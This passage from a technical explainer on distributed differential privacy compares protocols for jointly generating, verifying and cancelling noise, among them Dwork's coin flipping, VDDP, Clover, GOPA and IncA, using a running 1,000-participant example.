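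3. They generate one public coin for each secret bit. If the coin is 1, they flip the bit by replacing each piece with one minus that piece. If it is 0, they leave the bit alone.
4. They turn each bit into +1 or −1 and add up their pieces. Everyone now holds a piece of the noise, which they add to their piece of the true count before they recover the noisy total.

The public coins in step 3 make the secret bits fair. Ben can try to push the count up by sharing a 1 every time, but the public coin turns it into a 0 half the time. The others can't work out his bit, because they see only whether the coin flipped it.

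The public coins have to be fair even if some participants cheat. Each participant secretly shares two more bits, and then everyone reveals them. Cheaters can fix their own bits but can't make them depend on anyone else's. The participants feed all the bits into an extractor, a fixed formula that turns a long string with some bad bits in unknown places into a shorter string that is almost perfectly random. A simple extractor would check whether the sum of the bits is odd, which would give one fair coin if at least one bit were fair. Dwork and colleagues use an extractor that gives more than 1,000 coins from 2,000 bits, provided that more than two thirds of the bits are honest.

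With 1,000 participants, this method takes about 3,000 secret sharings to produce 1,000 coins. The usual method of flipping hidden coins has everyone contribute a bit to every coin, so it would take about a million sharings.

The more efficient method weakens privacy. Each participant knows their own secret bit and the public coin, so they can work out the resulting coin, which nobody knows in the usual method. Colluders can still subtract their coins from the total. The protocol prevents cheaters from ruining the count, but a designer has to add more coins to make up for the ones that colluders know.

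Dwork and colleagues suggest having a small group of facilitators generate the noise. Suppose ten of them contribute 60 coin flips each, which gives the noise a variance of 150. If three collude, they know 180 of the flips, and the other 420 supply a variance of 105. The surplus is 50%, as in the simple rule for Gaussian shares.

The whole protocol works only if fewer than a third of the participants, or of the facilitators, are faulty, counting both dropouts and colluders. The running example, with 300 faulty participants out of 1,000, is just within that limit. A participant who drops out after sharing a bit doesn't disrupt the protocol, because the others hold the pieces of that bit.

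Dwork and colleagues define the noise as the sum of the +1s and −1s divided by two, but their list of steps leaves out the division, so implementers need to add it. Without it, the noise from 600 coins is always even. The published count would then be odd exactly when the true count is odd, and someone who knows every answer but one could work out the last.

Their proof also calls for far more noise than necessary. It requires

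64 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

coins, which comes to about 6,760 for an epsilon of 0.34 and a delta of 0.00001. The variance would be 1,690 instead of 100. They put the excess down to approximations in the proof, and a direct calculation for 400 hidden coins gives nearly the same protection as Gaussian noise of variance 100.

Later work still uses coin flips but reduces the communication. *Efficient Noise Generation to Achieve Differential Privacy* describes a protocol in which the parties receive keys in advance and use them to compute their pieces of binomial noise without exchanging messages. *Simple and Efficient Binomial Protocols for Differential Privacy in MPC* (Case and Thomson, 2024) proposed binomial noise as an internet standard because it needs little computation, but the draft expired in January 2025.

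### Laplace noise from a few biased coins

Dwork and colleagues also show how to make noise with a delta of zero. They build a random whole number one binary digit at a time. If small numbers are to be more likely than large ones, with probabilities that fall off exponentially at scale R, the digits turn out to be independent. The digit worth 2^i is 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2^i / R)).

For a variance of 100, R is about 7.1. The binary digit worth 1 equals 1 with a probability of 0.46, the digit worth 8 with 0.24, and the digit worth 64 with only about 0.0001. Seven biased coins are enough for numbers up to 127, and larger numbers are so rare that a tiny delta accounts for them. The participants make each biased coin from an average of two hidden fair coins, so this noise can stay hidden from everyone.

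To get negative numbers as well, Dwork and colleagues flip one more coin for the sign. Taken literally, this counts zero twice, as +0 and −0, and makes it twice as likely as it should be. Epsilon for a count would rise from 0.14 to 0.83. Drawing two of the unsigned numbers and subtracting one from the other avoids the problem and gives exactly discrete Laplace noise.

### Computing noise from a hidden random number

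Ordinary software often makes noise by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and putting it into a formula. If u is such a number, −b · ln(u) follows an exponential distribution, and the difference between two of these values is Laplace noise with scale b. *Achieving Optimal Utility for Distributed Differential Privacy Using Secure Multiparty Computation* (Eigner, Kate and colleagues, 2015) has a few computing parties do this with secret-shared numbers. Each party contributes randomness to u, so one honest party is enough to make it unpredictable. The parties then evaluate the formula and add the result to the total without any of them seeing u or the noise.

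This achieves the original aim, because the noise has exactly the target variance as long as one computing party is honest, however many other parties or participants are dishonest. Eigner and colleagues point out that participants also don't have to agree in advance on how many of them are dishonest, as they do with enlarged shares. Participants can go offline once they have sent pieces of their data, but the computing parties must stay online because recovering any result requires all of them.

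Secure multiparty computation, which means calculating with values that nobody sees, can make simple formulas slow. Adding two secret-shared numbers requires no communication, but Eigner and colleagues count more than 15,000 operations for a logarithm with 32 bits of precision. In each of these operations, every party sends a message to every other, although the parties can do many of them at the same time.

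Capano and colleagues measured how long it takes today to draw the noise. The table gives their times, in seconds, over a wide-area network, where messages take longer to arrive.

| Noise | Three servers, one may collude | Three servers, one may cheat | Two servers, one may cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 6.2 | 7.4 | 34.9 |
| Gaussian | 18.6 | 18.8 | 107 |
| Discrete Gaussian | 233 | 262 | 1,638 |

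On a local network, the times were about a tenth of these. Defending against one cheating server out of three adds little time, but a defence that works with only two servers makes everything take at least four times as long.

Discrete Gaussian noise is slow to generate because the usual method draws a candidate, tests it and starts again if it fails. The number of attempts would reveal something about the noise, so the servers always make a fixed number, large enough that one will almost certainly pass. Skellam noise, which works well when participants draw their own shares, was the slowest here, taking about 20 minutes even on a local network.

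How much drawing the noise jointly slows training depends on what else the servers are doing. Capano and colleagues trained a small neural network with about 90,000 parameters on a local network. In federated learning, a training step took 0.25 seconds when participants drew the noise and 3.1 seconds with jointly drawn Gaussian noise. When the servers did all the training on encrypted data, a step took about 1,237 seconds when each server drew its own noise and 1,239 with jointly drawn noise. An organisation that already trains under encryption can therefore hide the noise with almost no extra training time.

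### Looking the noise up in a table

Franzese, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning*, replace the formula with tables. Suppose the noise should be 0 with probability 0.4, and −1 or +1 with probability 0.3 each. A table with 16 entries can hold six 0s, four −1s and four +1s, with two entries left blank. Picking an entry at random then gives roughly the right noise. If the entry is blank, the method uses a random entry from a second table, which is filled to correct for the rounding in the first. The chance of getting a blank every time shrinks exponentially with the number of tables. Franzese and colleagues use 64 tables with up to 65,536 entries each. The method works for any noise with whole-number values.

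Nobody may know which entry came up. For a table with four entries, the parties jointly create two encrypted random bits, a and b. They compute the four products

(1 − a)(1 − b), a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and ab,

exactly one of which is 1. They multiply each product by a table entry and add up the results, all under encryption. This gives the chosen entry, still encrypted. The parties always go through every table, so the time it takes reveals nothing.

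Franzese and colleagues compared their method with the fastest earlier method for generating discrete Gaussian noise. Both tolerate collusion by all parties but one, as long as everyone follows the protocol. The times are for generating one noise value on a local network. They tested two versions of the earlier method, and its figures are for whichever was faster in each case.

| Parties | Table method | Earlier method |
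|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 0.27 s |
| 4 | 0.07 s | 3.4 s |
| 8 | 0.06 s | 6.6 s |
| 16 | 0.06 s | 12.8 s |

Over a wide-area network, the table method took 0.25 seconds with 16 parties, while Franzese and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would take more than an hour. The table method barely slows down as parties join because they divide the calculation among themselves. But it sends more data, with 0.7 megabytes per noise value for two parties and 11.6 megabytes for 16.

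In the running example, the 1,000 participants could split their answers among 16 organisations, which would need only a quarter of a second and 12 megabytes to draw the noise. The standard deviation of the count would be 10 instead of 11.95, and no number of colluding participants could reduce the protection. But participants would have to trust that at least one of the 16 organisations is honest and that none of them breaks the rules.

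At the same rates, each training round for a model with a million parameters would take about 69 hours and 12 terabytes of data. Franzese and colleagues therefore tested accuracy on a much smaller task. They kept most of a language model fixed and trained only its final layers and a soft prompt, a short list of weights placed in front of the model's input. Ten simulated clients trained the model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with five runs for each kind of noise.

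| Noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continuous Gaussian added by a trusted server | 90.4% |
| Discrete Gaussian, as if drawn jointly | 89.7% |
| Participants' shares, allowing for 5 colluders | 88.5% |
| Participants' shares, allowing for 9 colluders | 83.4% |

Joint noise improves accuracy by about one percentage point over shares that allow for five colluders. That is no larger than the variation between runs, although the model did learn faster with joint noise. The improvement over shares that allow for nine colluders is six points. The experiment simulated the noise without running the joint protocol, so it did not measure the full training time. On this evidence, a small group has good reason to draw the noise jointly if it fears that nearly all of its members will collude. A group that fears collusion by half of its members can enlarge the shares instead and lose very little accuracy.

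## Checking that participants added the noise they promised

When several parties compute the noise jointly, no party has its own noise to falsify. In designs with less overhead, each participant or server draws its noise in private, and the others have to trust that it drew the right amount. Signed lists of survivors can't confirm this, because they only prove who took part.

### What false noise does to the total

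In the running example, each share of the noise has a variance of 1/7, or about 0.143, which allows for 200 dropouts and 100 colluders. Suppose nobody drops out, but 100 people cheat in the same way.

| What the 100 cheaters add | Variance of the total noise | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shares | 143 | 11.95 |
| Nothing | 129 | 11.3 |
| Independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
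| Pairs of values that cancel, r and −r | 129 | 11.3 |
| The same value r from everyone | 1,557 | 39.5 |

People who leave out their noise count as colluders, so the failure budget already covers them.

Having honest participants add larger shares can't offset excessive noise, because it would only increase the error. One person whose noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 does as much damage as the 100 people in the table. A protocol can limit this damage by making participants prove that their noise lies within a certain range. Honest Skellam shares fall outside −3 to 3 only about twice in a million draws, so the designer could set the limits there. But 100 cheaters could still raise the count by 300 by adding 3 each, whereas lying about their answers would change it by at most 100.

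Coordinated noise is harder to spot. If Ben draws r properly and Chloe adds −r, each value has the right distribution, but the two cancel out. The budget covers this too, as long as the designer still treats both of them as colluders. A designer who checks each share separately and finds them all correct might wrongly conclude that no allowance for colluders is necessary. Colluders can also harm accuracy by all adding the same value, which more than triples the standard deviation of the count.

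### Why the noise value itself proves nothing

With Skellam shares of this size, about 87% of honest participants draw 0, so revealing a noise value of 0 is not evidence of either cheating or honesty. An honest participant could also draw any other whole number, though this is less likely. Revealing the noise also removes the privacy protection it provided.

Checking is easier with many noise values, and a model with a million parameters needs a million from each party. But Sun and He (2025) warn in *VDDP* that checking many values still has limits. They later found a way to plant a backdoor in noise-generating software that weakens privacy by any chosen amount, while outsiders cannot distinguish its output from correct noise with any feasible computation.

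A reliable check therefore has to cover how a party made its noise. Sun and He's protocol does this for servers that each add noise to a total:

1. The server picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the number but its owner can't swap the number later.
2. The verifier, who checks the result, then picks a public random number for that server.
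3. The server adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the seed of a pseudorandom generator. A fixed formula turns the generator's output into noise.
4. The server publishes its noisy result with a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows that the result follows from the committed data, the committed number and the public number, without revealing anything else about the secret values.

For example, suppose arithmetic wraps around after 99. The server commits to 37 and the verifier picks 85, so the seed is 22. If seed 50 gives zero noise, the server could get it only if the verifier picked 13, which has a 1% chance. The server has to commit first because if the verifier had already announced 85, the server could have committed to 65 to get 50. The verifier never learns the 37, so it can't work out the seed or subtract the noise.

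This also prevents servers from cancelling each other's noise. Two servers may choose their secret numbers together, but the verifier adds an independent random public number to each, so the resulting seeds are independent. Sun and He prove that the noise values also stay independent, however the servers coordinate their choices. The verifier must pick its numbers honestly at random, because a verifier colluding with a server could choose a public number that suits that server.

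If the noisy count is 412, the server has to prove that it knows the particular values inside the commitments and that those values give 412. Proving only that some combination of data and noise gives 412 would prove nothing, because any data could give 412 with the right noise.

### Clients, servers and a verifier

Sun and He call their framework verifiable distributed differential privacy. Clients, the participants with the data, split it into pieces for several servers, which sum the pieces and add noise. The verifier is the analyst who wants the result. In Sun and He's example, the clients are a bank's account holders, the servers belong to its branches and departments, and the verifier is an outside auditor.

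Any number of clients and servers may cheat or collude. The verifier follows the protocol but may try to learn private data, and may pool what it learns with the colluders. Clients also prove that their data are valid, for example that an answer is 0 or 1. The verifier excludes anyone whose proof fails.

The verifier will reject a falsified result, except with negligible probability, however many servers cheat. Privacy still requires at least one honest server among those that hold pieces of a person's data. Each server adds a full copy of the noise so that one honest server is enough.

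A cheating server can still do damage by failing its check. The verifier needs every piece of a client's data, so it has to discard the data of every client who used that server. Sun and He suggest that each client send its pieces to only some of the servers. If six servers were split into two groups of three, one cheating server would spoil only the data of its own group's clients.

### Why the proof must not leak

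If a proof revealed the server's secret number, anyone could add the public number to it, regenerate the noise and subtract that noise from the published count. The count's differential privacy would then give no protection. A proof that data is valid could also reveal the data. The privacy guarantee therefore has to cover everything the verifier sees, including commitments and proofs.

Zero-knowledge proofs satisfy this requirement because they reveal only that the statement is true. Sun and He show that they are sufficient but not necessary. They take a standard proof that an answer is 0 or 1 and bias one of its random numbers, so that odd values are slightly more likely than even ones. Where the bias appears depends on the answer, so the proof leaks a little information about it. If odd values are 1.1 times as likely, the leak adds about 0.1 to epsilon. This version is not useful in itself,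 but it shows that a designer could, in principle, accept a small, known leak in exchange for a faster proof. Sun and He leave open whether faster proofs of this kind exist.

### What the proofs cost

Biswas and Cormode published an earlier protocol for the same setting in 2023. It adds up fair coin flips and proves each one correct. It takes more than 30 minutes to release a single number with an epsilon of 0.001 and a delta of 10^−10.

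Sun and He instead use discrete Laplace noise built from biased binary digits, much as Dwork and colleagues did in 2006. For noise with a variance of 100, the digit worth 1 should equal 1 with probability 0.4647. The server reads eight random bits as a number from 0 to 255 and sets the digit to 1 if the number is below 119, so the actual probability is 0.4648. The thresholds for later digits make up for the rounding in earlier ones, and the protocol uses just enough bits to keep epsilon within 5% of its target. In tests, the error was almost the same as with ideal discrete Laplace noise.

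The number of random bits grows only slowly as epsilon shrinks, while the number of coin flips grows at least in proportion to 1/epsilon. On 16 processor cores, servers produced their proofs between 50 and about 4,000,000 times as fast as with the earlier protocol. The speedup was smallest at large epsilons, and the largest figure relies on an estimate, because Sun and He did not measure running times above about three hours. Their comparison covers only the servers' proofs and leaves out the clients' proofs that their data is valid.

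For now, the method suits counts and sums better than model training. Training often uses discrete Gaussian noise, which is hard to prove was drawn correctly because drawing it takes a varying number of attempts, while the proof needs a fixed number of steps. Participants who each add a small share of the noise could in principle use the same four steps, but 1,000 participants would need 1,000 proofs, each about a message that the server can't read.

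### A statistical check among three servers

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) uses a lighter check in a system called Clover. Participants train a model together, but each sends only its largest changes to the model, often less than 1% of the total, split among three servers. Clover assumes that at most one server breaks the rules and that none collude. Each server adds discrete Gaussian noise with half the target variance to every model parameter, so two honest servers together supply the full amount.

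To check server 1's noise, server 2 draws masking noise from the same distribution. The servers add the two in secret-shared form and reveal only the sum to server 3. The sum should look like noise with the full target variance, so server 3 compares it with a sample it draws with that variance.

It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at what fraction of each sample lies at or below every possible value and takes the largest gap between the two fractions. With d parameters and a significance level of α, the noise fails if this gap exceeds

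√(½ · ln(2/α)) · √(2/d).

Xu and colleagues set α at 0.05. For their smaller model, with 431,080 parameters, the limit is 0.0029, or about 0.3 percentage points. The test would be useless for the running example, because a single count has only one noise value.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a little manipulation can pass the test, but argue that the test keeps it insignificant. This holds for a server that reduces its noise variance by a percent or two, but not for one that replaces one of the 431,080 values with an enormous number. That replacement changes the gap by at most 1/431,080, so the noise passes almost as often as honest noise does, and the value could wreck the model. Server 3 could catch this by also checking the largest value in the sum.

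The test also doesn't check which parameter gets which value. A malicious server can draw noise from the correct distribution, then rearrange it so that the positive values go to parameters it wants to increase. Rearranging doesn't change the set of values, so the noise still passes. Independent noise partly cancels across rounds, so the total after 100 rounds is typically about 10 times as large as after one. Noise rearranged to shift each parameter in the same direction every round would move it by about 80 times one round's standard deviation. Sun and He's proof prevents both attacks because the seed determines every value and its position.

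Honest servers can also fail these tests. At a significance level of 0.05, correct noise fails about one test in 20. With three tests per round, about 14% of rounds would end without a result, and only about one training run in 1,000 would get through 45 rounds. A level of one in a million would avoid this and roughly double the permitted gap.

The check also weakens privacy somewhat. The sum of server 1's noise and the mask reveals something about the noise, although Xu and colleagues state that it reveals nothing. The noise and the mask have the same variance, so half the sum is a reasonable estimate of the noise. If server 3 subtracts that estimate from the total, only half of server 1's variance remains hidden from it. For a target variance of 100, servers 1 and 2 each add 50, but only 25 + 50 = 75 remains hidden from server 3. If the servers take turns in the three roles, each gains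 this advantage over the others. Raising each server's variance from 50 to 67 would restore the target.

Xu and colleagues measured the combined overhead of all their integrity checks, including those on how the servers add up the updates. With the checks, the servers exchanged about 2.67 times as much data and took up to 3.67 times as long. For the smaller model, a round went from about 8 seconds to 28. Participants sent almost no extra data.

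### Withdrawing after seeing the noise

A participant who has to use the noise it committed to can still look at the result and then decide whether to withdraw, which is called selective dropout. Every message the server accepts is correct, but the accepted messages are no longer a fair sample.

Selective withdrawal has little effect on the count when noise shares are small. Suppose each of the 100 colluders in the running example withdraws if their noise is negative. With Skellam shares, about six of them leave, and the noise of those who stay raises the count by about 7 on average, which is less than the count's standard deviation of 11.95. Other people's privacy doesn't suffer, because the budget never included the colluders' noise.

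With local noise, each person adds a variance of 100, so each withdrawal removes much more noise. The same trick with Gaussian noise would raise the count by about 400, which is more than its standard deviation of 316.

*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) studies selective dropout in that second setting. Each person belongs to one of k categories and sends a report with full local noise, and the server estimates how many people are in each category. The results don't carry over directly to distributed noise because the server reads every report, which it must never do when each person adds only a small share of the noise.

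They first show why the order of messages matters here too. If the server sends its random number first and the person can see the resulting report, the person can try one private random number after another and submit the best result with a valid proof. If one report in 100 is good enough, the person will almost always find one within 1,000 tries. Their protocol therefore takes three messages. The person commits to an answer and a random number, the server replies with its own random number, and the person sends the report with a proof. Only one report is then valid, so the person can only send it or withdraw.

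Another approach hides the report from the person who sends it. The Vɛrity protocol does this with encrypted computation, but the client and the server each need more than 20 minutes to process a single yes-or-no answer. Sun and colleagues' protocol takes less than half a second per person, with about a kilobyte of messages. They modelled the network delays and measured the computation on server hardware, so an ordinary phone would probably take longer.

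### How much damage withdrawal can do

Sun and colleagues measure the error as the sum of the errors in all k categories. With n people and an epsilon of at most 1, honest noise gives an expected error of the order of

k√n / ε.

If m people are corrupt, the attack adds an error of the order of

- m√k / ε, if they can only withdraw
- mk / ε, if they can send any report they like.

These bounds hold for Hadamard Response, for RAPPOR, which Google has used to collect software statistics, and for PI-RAPPOR, a compact version of RAPPOR. In RAPPOR, each report contains a noisy yes or no for every category. If corrupt participants can send anything, they can all send the same report, so their errors add up in all k categories. If they can only withdraw, each has one random report, which pushes some categories up and others down. Withdrawing it therefore helps the attack in some categories and hurts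 it in others, so the total effect grows only with √k.

Sun and colleagues simulated these attacks with a million people (10% of them corrupt), 4,095 categories and an epsilon of 1. The figures compare the total error with the error when everyone is honest.

| Method | Corrupt people can only withdraw | Corrupt people can send anything |
|---|---|---|
| PI-RAPPOR | 1.18–1.19 times | about 122 times |
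| Hadamard Response | 1.26–1.29 times | 125–126 times |
| HST | 1.17 times | 1.70 times |

Proofs remove nearly all the damage in the first two methods, though they don't stop participants from withdrawing. They matter much less for HST, where each person sends a single bit and public random numbers determine what that bit can change.

How much the proofs help depends heavily on the number of categories. With three categories and 1% of people corrupt, withdrawal alone made PI-RAPPOR's error about 4.0 times as large as with honest people, and Hadamard Response's about 3.6 times as large. A large survey with few possible answers therefore can't rely on proofs alone.

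If participants' software can't produce proofs, the server can look for suspicious patterns in the reports. For Hadamard Response, Sun and colleagues limit how many times the same report can count. With 4,095 categories, this reduced the error from about 125 times the honest level to between 1.13 and 1.15 times, but with three categories it made no difference. They tested the limit only against an attack in which all corrupt participants send the same report, and the bound they proved is weaker than the one available with proofs. This kind of check doesn't work with secure aggregation, because the server never sees individual reports.

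### When a server withdraws

Selective dropout is more serious when a few servers add the noise. In Sun and He's protocol, a malicious server can wait for the others to publish their parts and then refuse to publish its own. The verifier gets no usable result, but the malicious server gets one that is protected only by the honest servers' noise. If the organisers run the protocol again, the malicious server gets a second noisy result about the same people. The epsilons of the two results add up, so organisers have to count a failed run as a release.

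Repeated runs also let the server choose its noise. If it withdraws whenever its noise is negative, the final result always includes positive noise from that server. Dwork and colleagues' coin-flipping protocol avoids this because the other participants can finish generating the noise if someone leaves after the public coins appear.

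## Adding cancelling noise between participants

Small noise shares protect people only if nobody can read their individual messages, so the methods described so far rely on secure aggregation or on several servers. Participants who exchange messages directly, such as a group of hospitals without a common server, may have neither. They can mask their values with large random terms that cancel in pairs, and add a little noise that stays in the total.

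Unlike the masks in secure aggregation, the large terms are Gaussian noise added in ordinary arithmetic. They hide a message only approximately, but if one of them fails to cancel, the total has a limited error instead of becoming meaningless.

### Three people with shared terms

Ana, Ben and Chloe again answer 1, 0 and 1. As with masks, one person in each pair adds a shared random number and the other subtracts it. Each person also adds a small amount of noise that nobody else knows.

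| Participant | Answer | Small noise | Shared terms | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +1 | +31 (with Ben), −12 (with Chloe) | 21 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | −31 (with Ana), +25 (with Chloe) | −8 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | +12 (with Ana), −25 (with Ben) | −12 |

Everyone may see the last column. The three numbers add up to 1, which is the true count of 2 plus small noise of −1.

Suppose Ben colludes and reveals everything he knows. The adversary can remove his terms from the other two messages, which leaves −10 for Ana and 13 for Chloe. The 12 that Ana and Chloe share still hides both answers. The adversary can only cancel it by adding the two numbers, which gives 3, the sum of their two yeses and their small noise of +1.

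If Ana and Chloe had shared no term with each other, Ben's information would reduce their messages to 2 and 1. Each of them would then have only the small noise, which is far too weak to protect one person alone. Protection therefore depends on who shares terms with whom and on how many participants are honest.

### How large the shared terms must be

Let a be the variance of each small noise term and b the variance of each shared term. Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, collect the variances of all messages, and the correlations between them, in a covariance matrix R. For honest participants with shared terms,

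R = aI + bL,

where I is the identity matrix and L describes the network. L has each person's number of honest partners on its diagonal and −1 for every pair that shares a term. The privacy loss depends on the largest diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, R⁻¹. For one release of a count, participant i is as well protected as by ordinary Gaussian noise with variance 1/[R⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

If all h honest participants share terms with each other, the entry is

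[R⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 1/(ha) + (1 − 1/h)/(a + hb).

The first part measures how much the total reveals about a person, and the second measures how much more the individual messages reveal. For a target variance of 100, the two parts must add up to at most 1/100. If the shared terms are very large, the second part is negligible and a is 100/h, as in the n − t − s rule. Smaller shared terms require everyone to add a little more small noise.

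### When a partner disappears

If Chloe drops out after the three have agreed on their cancelling terms, Ana's and Ben's messages add up to 13. Their true count is 1, and most of the error comes from the −12 and +25 that Chloe's message would have cancelled.

Ana and Ben lose no privacy, because the leftover terms are extra noise that the adversary doesn't know. A dropout therefore ruins accuracy here, instead of weakening privacy as it does with ordinary noise shares.

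A colluder can exploit this by leaving on purpose. If Chloe colludes, the adversary subtracts her shared terms from 13 and gets 0, while everyone else has only the useless total.

The damage is severe in the running example. The first three rows each meet the target with 700 honest survivors. The standard deviations are for the count of participants who stayed, if nobody corrects the total.

| Variance of small noise, per person | Variance of each shared term | Nobody missing | 1 missing | 200 missing |
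|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 121 | 1,518 |
| 0.157 | 1.57 | 12.5 | 41.5 | 501 |
| 0.286 | 0.285 | 16.9 | 23.9 | 214 |
| 100 (local noise) | none | 316 | 316 | 283 |

In the first row, one missing person makes the error ten times as large, and 200 missing people make it five times the error with local noise. A designer who expects dropouts can increase the small noise and reduce the shared terms, as in the third row, but most of the advantage over local noise is still lost when 200 people drop out.

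In *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience*, Hong, Lin and Duan (2024) keep a server and give every participant both individual and pairwise noise. They set the noise variances for the largest numbers of stragglers and colluders the designer expects, then balance the two kinds of noise to help training converge.

### GOPA and the links among honest participants

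*An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2022) developed this approach into a protocol called GOPA. Each participant shares noise terms with only some of the others, which reduces the number of messages.

The guarantee requires the honest participants who remain to form a connected network, meaning that a chain of shared terms links any two of them and passes only through others in that group. If that holds and the shared terms are large enough, the small noise only has to protect the total.

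Colluders who split the honest participants into separate groups give the adversary a total for each group, as in Grining and colleagues' smart-metering protocol. In the running example, the small noise from a cut-off group of ten people has a combined variance of 1.4 instead of 100, so by the exact condition their epsilon is about 3.6 instead of 0.34.

Choosing partners at random makes such a cut unlikely. Suppose each of the 1,000 participants has 10 partners, and 300 participants drop out or collude. The chance that at least one of the 700 remaining honest participants has only partners who dropped out or colluded is about 0.4%, which is far too high for a delta of 0.00001. With 20 partners each, the chance falls to about one in 60 million. The GOPA paper proves that the number of partners needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of participants.

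With fewer partners, each shared term must be larger, so dropouts are no less harmful. With 20 partners, a typical term in the first row of the table would need a standard deviation of roughly 30 instead of 3.8. One missing person would still leave an error of more than 100.

GOPA therefore repairs the total by rolling back the noise shared with Chloe. When Ana and Ben notice that she is gone, each removes that term from their message. Ana's message becomes 33 and Ben's becomes −33. The two messages add up to 0, which is the true count of 1 plus the small noise of −1.

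If Ben drops out before correcting his message, his +25 stays in the total. Unlike mask recovery in secure aggregation, this repair requires each partner to make the correction themselves, but participants can do it without a coordinator.

The repair also removes the protection that the leftover terms happened to give. Only the survivors' small noise remains, so the designer has to choose its size to allow for dropouts and colluders, as with ordinary shares.

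As with masks, a late message can expose someone. If Ana and Ben send both their original and their corrected numbers, anyone can work out the terms they shared with Chloe. Subtracting those terms from the −12 she sends late leaves 1, which only her small noise protects. Participants can avoid this by correcting their numbers before they first send them.

Sabater and colleagues also use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so participants can show they computed their messages correctly. This version needs some central structure, though a blockchain could replace it.

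### IncA's gradual messages

*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, by Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, presents a protocol, IncA, in which each participant generates their own cancelling noise instead of using shared terms. They remove this noise over a series of messages. Their private value enters the calculation a little at a time.

Let u be a participant's value plus their small permanent noise, and let T be the number of exchange steps. The participant draws T large noise values η₁ to η_T and splits u into T + 1 pieces:

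- The first piece is u/(T + 1) + η₁.
- The piece for step t, before the last step, is u/(T + 1) − η_t + η_{t+1}.
- The last piece is u/(T + 1) − η_T.

Each noise value is added to one piece and subtracted from another, so the pieces add up to u. Suppose T = 2 and Ana's answer of 1 plus her permanent noise of +2 gives u = 3. If she draws the noise values 8 and −5, her pieces are 9, −12 and 6.

Each participant starts with their first piece as their current number. In each step, participants send their current number to a partner, keep half of it and add half of any number they receive. Then they add their next piece. Ben's pieces are −4, 9 and −8, and Chloe's are 6, −3 and 0. In step 1, Ana sends to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana. In step 2, they send in the opposite direction.

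| | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | −4.5 | 9.5 |
| Ben | −4 | 11.5 | −3.25 |
| Chloe | 6 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Sum | 11 | 5 | 3 |

The final numbers add up to 3, which is the true count of 2 plus permanent noise of 1. All the large noise has cancelled, and each final number mixes several people's data. The participants can add these numbers openly.

Each early piece contains only a fraction of the value, so it needs less noise than if the whole value entered at once. If a participant leaves and their noise remains uncancelled, the smaller noise does less damage.

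Participants who miss a few steps can rejoin, and in the last step they cancel all the noise they have added. If a partner is offline, the sender notices and keeps the half that the partner would have received. Only a participant who is absent at the end leaves uncancelled noise. Some of the others' data is also lost, because it has already mixed into the absent participant's current number. If Chloe disappears after step 1, her −2 is lost, and Ana's and Ben's final numbers add up to 5 instead of 3. The remaining participants can partly correct for this because they know how much of everyone's data has entered the calculation, which depends only on who was online.

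### What IncA guarantees

The adversary knows who messaged whom, and sees all the final numbers and every message that a colluder sends or receives. Each message gives it an equation whose unknowns are honest people's values and noise.

When one honest participant sends another a message the adversary doesn't see, these equations have more than one solution. Moving some value from the sender to the recipient, and adjusting the noise to match, changes nothing the adversary sees. With H honest participants, the guarantee requires H − 1 independent shifts of this kind. The equations then determine the sum of the honest participants' values but not how it is divided among them.

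Under this condition and without dropouts, each person's permanent noise in IncA provably needs a variance only slightly above the target divided by H. With 900 honest people in the running example, that variance is 0.111, and the standard deviation of the count is 10.5. The n − t rule gives the same values for secure aggregation.

The cancelling noise must also be large enough. The required amount depends on the pattern of messages, and the proof gives no simple formula for it.

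It is sufficient that a path of messages the adversary doesn't see leads from each honest participant to every other honest participant, counting messages from all steps. Changing partners helps, because the required H − 1 shifts don't exist if everyone keeps the same partners and the adversary sees every message from two honest participants. A single colluder can see all of those messages if it is the permanent partner of both.

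The estimate of how large a share of colluders IncA can tolerate is based on simulations that check whether random partners produce enough independent shifts. When half of the participants colluded, there were enough independent shifts in all 100,000 runs for every group size tested, from 100 to 5,000 people. The largest group needed slightly more than 15 messages per person. In another test with 100 people, an eavesdropper saw a random half of all messages. Every run again succeeded with enough steps, but there were only 100 runs per setting.

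These percentages aren't proven limits. Even 100,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in 100,000, which is higher than the delta in the running example. Adding a few extra steps would be a sensible precaution.

IncA's advantage over independent noise is large when nobody drops out. In Muffliato, an earlier decentralised method, participants add independent noise and repeatedly average their numbers. For 1,024 people with values between 0 and 1, an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001, Muffliato's mean squared error is at least 0.18, compared with about 0.002 for IncA without colluders. Muffliato's figure is also for a weaker adversary, with the privacy loss averaged over the adversary's possible positions. Against IncA's adversary, Muffliato would do no better than local noise.

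With dropouts, the permanent noise must be larger. If W is the total amount of honest data that enters, with each complete value counting as 1, the variance per person must exceed

target variance · (H − 1) / (W − 1)².

Suppose 200 of the 900 honest people leave for good after entering, on average, half of their value. Then W is 800, and the variance rises from 0.111 to 0.141.

Some participants leave too early to exchange enough unseen messages. A second version of the theorem handles this case by applying the condition only to a well-connected group that includes all the honest survivors. Its printed formula counts the members of that group but takes W from all honest participants, while the proof works only if both come from the group. With 700 people in the group, the printed formula gives a variance of 0.109, which is lower than the variance with no dropouts. The corrected formula gives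 0.143, the same as the n − t − s rule.

### How dropouts affect IncA's error

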